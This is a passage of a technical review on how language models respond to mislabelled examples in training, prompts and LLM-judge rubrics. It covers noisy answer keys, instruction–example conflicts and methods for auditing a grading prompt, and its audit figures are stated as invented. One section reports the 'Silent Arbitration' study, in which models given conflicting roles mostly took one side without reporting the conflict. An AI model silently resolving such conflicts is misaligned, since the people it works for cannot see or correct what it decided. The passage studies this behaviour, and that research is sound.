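When half of the answer key was wrong, the model at first improved on both the mislabelled problems and the others, presumably because what it learned from the correct answers carried over. Later it fell behind on the mislabelled ones. Yang and colleagues used the early period to repair the key. They replaced an answer in the key with the model's most common answer if the latter stayed the same and became more frequent. With half the key wrong, this raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9%.

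In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used errors that were easier to copy, replacing correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most of the models they tested performed well when up to 30% of the answer key was wrong. Qwen models kept improving on math and science even at 70%. Llama models got worse on those subjects once half the key was wrong, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which are rare in training data.

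One small Llama model earned almost the same rewards in math training no matter how much of the answer key was wrong, so it evidently learned to give the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones. It often reached correct answers through steps that didn't justify them, according to another language model used as a judge. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the Llama model was memorizing answers, while the Qwen models were learning methods that also worked on other problems.

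This difference can appear even between versions of the same Llama model. The base version was trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. After that, it improved even with 70% of the answer key wrong, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version didn't improve at all. What a model already knows therefore affects how it responds to errors in training, much as it does in a prompt.

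### The missing comparison

None of these studies settles whether a prompt or training passes on more of a demonstrator's errors. The only study to put identical examples in a prompt and in training used models from 2021 or earlier, which barely learned some of the tasks. The studies of weak supervisors used better models but compared a handful of examples in a prompt with thousands in training. The reinforcement learning studies didn't put their corrupted answers in a prompt.

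A better experiment would use a current model and a task with at least three labels. It would put the same examples in the prompt and in the training data, at several sizes from about ten to a thousand, which fit easily in the prompts of today's models. At each size, the error rate would stay the same while the kind of error changed:

- random mistakes
- a consistent rule that the model wouldn't expect
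- mistakes that the model tends to make anyway

The main measure would be how often the model makes the kind of error shown in the demonstrations on new questions that it answers correctly when given correct examples.

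## Specifying and supervising by example

People put examples in prompts mainly to show a model what they want, such as the tone of a letter or the layout of a table, or to show it how to judge other models' work. Researchers now use model judges to label datasets and score benchmarks, so one bad example in a judge's prompt can affect thousands of grades.

### One odd label in a grading prompt

Suppose a company wants a model to grade the replies of its customer service chatbot. The prompt contains a short rubric: mark a reply PASS if it is polite, accurate and solves the customer's problem, and FAIL otherwise. Six graded examples follow. The fourth, a polite and accurate reply that promises a refund for a broken kettle, is graded FAIL.

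The author may have typed the wrong word, or may have added the example to show that the company doesn't let the chatbot promise refunds. The judge could respond in at least three ways.

| What the judge does | If FAIL was a slip | If FAIL was intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the label and passes good replies that promise refunds | Right | Overrules the author |
| Copies the label and fails replies that promise refunds | Wrong about refunds | Right |
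| Generalizes from the label and grades every reply more strictly | Wrong about many replies | Right about refunds, wrong about other replies |

No response is right in both columns. As with flipped labels, the example looks the same whether its author meant it or made a mistake, so a judge that reliably corrects mistakes will also override an author who intended an unusual rule.

Among thousands of labels from hired annotators, most odd ones are probably mistakes. But people who write six examples by hand often include a case because the instruction doesn't cover it, so an odd label there is more likely to be deliberate.

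The author can also choose clearer examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous examples, which fit several rules, from identifying ones, which fit only one. The kettle example is ambiguous, because the reply might have failed for its length or its tone. The author could add a second reply, marked PASS, that is identical except that it offers to check whether the customer qualifies for a refund instead of promising one. This would rule out most other explanations. A sentence in the rubric banning promises of refunds would be clearer still, provided the judge follows it.

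### Instructions that go against habit

Small models often don't follow such a sentence. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told Qwen3.5 models, without giving examples, to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. The table gives the share of questions on which the model still gave the ordinary answer, counting only questions it got right under ordinary instructions.

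| Parameters | Wrong option (reading test) | Opposite sentiment (film reviews) | Doubled answer (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The largest model mostly complied, but not every increase in size helped. The arithmetic figures for the two smallest models mean little, because those models solved fewer than 20 of the 180 problems in the first place.

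How often the models followed the instruction also depended heavily on its wording. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model ignored the instruction 57% of the time on average, but the results varied so much across the three wordings that it must have followed one almost every time and mostly ignored another. The models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

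### Examples that contradict the instruction

Jiao and colleagues distinguish examples that contradict what a model knows from examples that contradict each other. In a prompt with a rubric, examples can also contradict the instruction.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on conflicts between messages with different priority. The system message should take priority, followed by the user's current message, the earlier conversation and the output of software tools. GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9% on the plain tasks to 70.0% when messages conflicted. The best open model, Qwen-2 72B, fell from 87.6% to 47.8%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

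In one test, which resembles giving the model a bad example, the system message sets a formatting rule and an earlier reply in the conversation breaks it. Across six models, this lowered the average score for following the rule from 79.6% to 68.9%. The score was 59.5% when the user's earlier message had conflicted with the rule, and 17.7% when the current message did too. Adding a statement of the priority order to the prompt made no noticeable difference, but stricter wording of the main instruction raised the average score on one classification task from 25.9% to 47.0%.

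Repeated bad examples can do much more damage. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told 13 models to answer every question in a certain way, for example with "USA". They then inserted up to 50 turns in which the assistant had answered "EU" instead, and asked another question. On average, the models followed the instruction 27% of the time when the required answer was a fixed phrase, and 43% when it was a full response such as a translation. For fixed phrases, the averages ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, and general ability didn't predict which models would keep following the instruction.

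Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when the phrase was true or fitted its values, such as "The earth is round", but 6% of the time when the phrase was false or conflicted with its values. Most models showed a much smaller difference. In a model like Claude Opus 4.6, contradictory examples seem to override unusual rules more easily than other instructions.

An instruction's fragility also depends on the format of the answer. In a follow-up with three models, an instruction to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" was about as fragile as the fixed-phrase instructions, even though the model had to read the question. Instructions to write a few sentences of varied text were less fragile. Many judges reply with a single word or number, so they may be especially easy to mislead. Reasoning before answering helped, as it did with the running totals, but didn't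 solve the problem.

A single ordinary sentence may sometimes be enough to override an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, using 870 pairs of words. When told to read "letter" as "mouse", the model tends to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". The instruction raised the average probability of the substituted word from 0% to 59%. But when an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the instruction and the question, "mouse" again became the more likely completion. Without the instruction, the extra sentence had little effect.

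This is weaker evidence of disobedience than it seems. The instruction covers how to read "letter", not which word to write, so "mouse" doesn't clearly break it. The extra sentence also contains "mouse", which may have made the model more likely to repeat it.

Examples that agree with the instruction don't reliably help either. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that adding three examples to very simple instructions improved the accuracy of 15 of 20 models, but the gains were inconsistent and not statistically significant.

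### Conflicts that models don't report

A judge that noticed the odd grade on the kettle example could mention it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report conflicts. They gave five small or medium-sized models two opposing roles at once, such as buyer and seller, with equal authority. The models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether they could satisfy both roles. When they had an ordinary task, they stated the conflict in only 22% of their answers. Another 36% mentioned some tension, and 42% contained no sign of a conflict.

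In 45% of the answers, the model took one side. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of those leaned toward one role. With the buyer and seller roles, 48% of answers favored the buyer outright and 14% the seller, so someone reading only the answers might not realize that the prompt had asked for both.

The study tested conflicts between roles, not between a rubric and an example, but the gap suggests a simple precaution. Before using a prompt, its writer can ask the model in a separate conversation whether any example contradicts the instructions. The study doesn't show how many false alarms this would produce, because every pair of roles it tested was meant to conflict.

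Some tests may even discourage models from reporting conflicts. In *IHEval*, a model generally loses points if it asks for clarification, because the priority order already settles what it should do. That penalty makes sense when a stranger's message conflicts with the developer's instructions, but less sense when the same person wrote both the rubric and the example.

Asking a model to predict its own behavior is less useful. Camassa and Shiller asked their models whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction only 14% of the time, although it nearly always did.

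### How examples affect model judges

Examples can distort an LLM judge's grades even if every label is right. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. The prompt contained four graded examples, and the researchers varied how many were graded Yes. The judge graded the same 200 answers each time, so any change in its grades came from the prompt. The table gives the results for one of the two datasets. The human consensus was to accept 56.5% of the answers.

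| Grades in the examples | Answers the judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

Three examples graded Yes made the judge far too lenient, but three graded No didn't make it too strict. The other dataset showed the same pattern, with acceptance 19.5 points above the human level after three Yes grades. A developer who used a prompt with only Yes grades could report progress that hadn't happened.

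Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans toward Yes, so Yes examples add to the lean while No examples only cancel it. Such a lean is hard to see in the table, since the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did when the examples were balanced. Each dataset also had only one set with three Yes grades, and that set contained a different mix of question types. In tests with a single example, scores were also 5 to 7 points higher after a Yes than after a No, but the model that wrote the answers had seen the example too.

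The table also shows why an author shouldn't check only the average grade. With the first balanced set, the judge disagreed with people on 82 of the 200 answers, more than the 73 with the lenient prompt. Its acceptance rate was still within one point of the human rate because its errors happened to cancel out.

The choice of examples can matter as much as their balance. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, added four randomly chosen examples to judges' prompts, each labelled by a majority vote of human annotators. Most judges improved. For instance, the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's scores for summaries and human scores rose from 0.49 to 0.60. But examples that help one judge may harm another. When judges assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 65% to 55% and raised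 Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 55% to 66%.

### Repairing the examples

Several methods try to find or fix bad examples before the model uses them. As with imitation learning, each needs information that the examples don't contain.

In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2024) add errors to a set of clean labels and train a small model to read ten examples at once and write out the correct label for each. They then put the corrected examples in a larger model's prompt. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) when half the labels in the collection were wrong.

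| Task | Examples left alone | Examples relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing paraphrases | 52.5% | 67.4% |
| Film reviews, five levels | 26.4% | 36.2% |
| Detecting hate speech | 50.3% | 64.0% |

Other ways of using the clean labels were less reliable. The researchers trained a classifier on them to identify doubtful examples, then either moved these to the start of the prompt or dropped them. On paraphrases, moving them cut accuracy from 70.3% to 52.7% even when every label was correct, and dropping them cut it to 44.6%. The classifier was wrong about nearly a fifth of the paraphrases, so it probably caused many good examples to be moved or dropped.

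Relabelling can also replace right labels with wrong ones. When 10% of the film review labels were wrong, relabelling reduced the share of correct labels from 90% to 67%. Task accuracy still rose slightly, from 33.6% to 36.8%, possibly because the new labels were more consistent with one another. Consistency also made labels more useful in the coherence experiments.

The clean set contained 10% of the training data, or several hundred examples per task. Someone with that many could simply choose the prompt's ten examples from that set.

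Gao and colleagues do without clean labels and use the model's own expectations instead. They measure an example's perplexity, which is high when a model finds the text surprising:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

Wrong answers tend to raise perplexity, but so do hard questions. The method therefore compares each example only with similar ones:

1. Choose examples for the prompt in the usual way.
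2. For each one, find its nearest neighbors in the collection.
3. Rank the example and its neighbors by perplexity.
4. If the example is in the more surprising half, replace it with the closest neighbor in the other half.

When 60% of the example answers to science questions were replaced with irrelevant text, this method raised the share of exactly correct answers from 29.3% to 48.1%, still well below the roughly 68% the model reached with correct examples. The method assumes that most examples are right. That was false in this test, but the wrong answers were easy to spot because they were unrelated to the questions. Plausible mistakes raise perplexity less, so they are harder for the method to detect.

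The filter would also tend to remove the kettle example if the model gives FAIL a low probability after a polite, helpful reply. It is less likely to remove examples of an intended rule if most similar examples also follow that rule, because the model would give all their labels about the same probability.

An author can also keep a mistake in the prompt and mark it as one. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo four worked problems, each with a right explanation and a wrong one. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, which comes to 624 pages a year. The wrong explanation scrambles the same numbers and starts with 624 pages a week for each friend. Adding the wrong explanations to the right ones raised accuracy from 69.2% to 79.0% on grade-school math and from 40.8% to 56.8% on a set of factual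 questions.

It isn't clear that the model learned which mistakes to avoid. In a preliminary test, Chia and colleagues tried five kinds of wrong explanation, including one about an unrelated subject, and all of them helped. The comparison was also fairly weak, because on three of the seven datasets, ordinary worked examples did worse than examples that gave only the answer. Marking bad examples had mixed results in the experiments on misconduct.

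A similar idea failed for classification. In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) put a model's wrong predictions in the prompt next to the correct labels. This consistently did worse than ordinary examples, and performance fell further as the share of corrections grew. They conclude that the corrections confused the model about the task. The results may differ because a wrong explanation can show where the reasoning failed, whereas a wrong label beside the right one adds very little. A prompt full of corrections might also teach the model that its first answer is usually wrong.

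Yet another option is to leave the prompt alone and adjust the grades afterwards. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that a judge's underlying score depends on the human score and on features that people weigh differently, such as length. With one feature, the model is

judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

They estimate β and γ from a small set of human grades, then solve for the human score. For example, if β is 1 and the judge adds half a point per paragraph, the correction subtracts the same amount. This improved agreement with people for six judges on two benchmarks. But if a bad example affected only replies that promise refunds, the correction would need a feature that identifies those replies.

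The table shows what each method adds and how it would treat an unusual rule.

| Method | Information it adds | An unusual rule that the author intended |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Several hundred clean labels | Survives if the clean labels follow it |
| Filtering by perplexity | What the model expects, and similar examples | Probably disappears unless most similar examples follow it |
| Right and wrong explanations | Which reasoning the author rejects | The author can show it directly |
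| Predictions with corrections | The model's own mistakes | The author can show it, but accuracy fell in tests |
| Adjusting grades afterwards | Human grades | Survives if the graders apply it and a feature identifies the cases |

### Auditing a judge's prompt

An author who suspects one label can measure its effect by changing it. For the customer service judge, the audit would go as follows:

1. Collect replies that aren't in the prompt, including plenty of the suspect kind. Here there are 200, of which 40 promise a refund.
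2. Have the judge grade them with the rubric alone.
3. Grade them again with the six examples as written.
4. Change the kettle example from FAIL to PASS, leave everything else alone, and grade them a third time.
5. Compare the last two sets of grades reply by reply.

All the results below are invented.

| Prompt | Refund promises passed (of 40) | Other replies passed (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 30 | 100 |
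| Examples as written | 12 | 92 |
| Kettle example changed to PASS | 28 | 101 |

When the label changed, the judge's verdict changed with it, from FAIL to PASS, on 17 of the 40 refund promises (43%) and 12 of the 160 other replies (8%). The verdict went from PASS to FAIL on one refund promise and three other replies, so the totals understate how many verdicts changed. The judge seems to have learned something fairly specific about refunds.

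If the 18 changes among refund promises were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 17 going from FAIL to PASS would be about 1 in 14,000. In the first run, the judge failed 10 refund promises without seeing any examples, so the kettle example needn't be the reason for those failures.

Grading everything twice with the same prompt would make the result more reliable, since a judge's answers can vary by chance. If five grades change between identical runs, a handful of changes after an edit is weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

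The second concerns the balance of grades. The original prompt had three examples of each grade, but the edited one has four PASS and two FAIL, which might make the judge more lenient in general. To test this, the author can restore the kettle example to FAIL and replace an ordinary FAIL example with an ordinary PASS one. If three refund promises and ten other replies then go from FAIL to PASS, balance would explain most of the changes among the other replies but few of those among the refund promises.

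The author's next step depends on whether the FAIL label was intended. If it was a slip, the judge copied it, and correcting the label fixes most of the damage. If it was intended, the judge still wrongly passes 12 out of 40 refund promises. In that case, the author should state the rule in the rubric, add the matching example that only offers to check, and rerun the audit.

The audit measures the effect of a label but doesn't check whether the judge's grades are right. To check the grades, Calderon and colleagues recommend having at least three people grade 50 to 100 items. Their test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the judge and that person each agree with the others. A random sample of that size might contain very few refund promises, so a judge could pass the test and still misgrade nearly all of them.

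If hardly any grades change, the judge may have ignored the label, which is good only if the label was a mistake. Or another example may demonstrate the same rule. If two of the six examples fail a reply for promising a refund, changing one may have little effect, and the author should change both at once.
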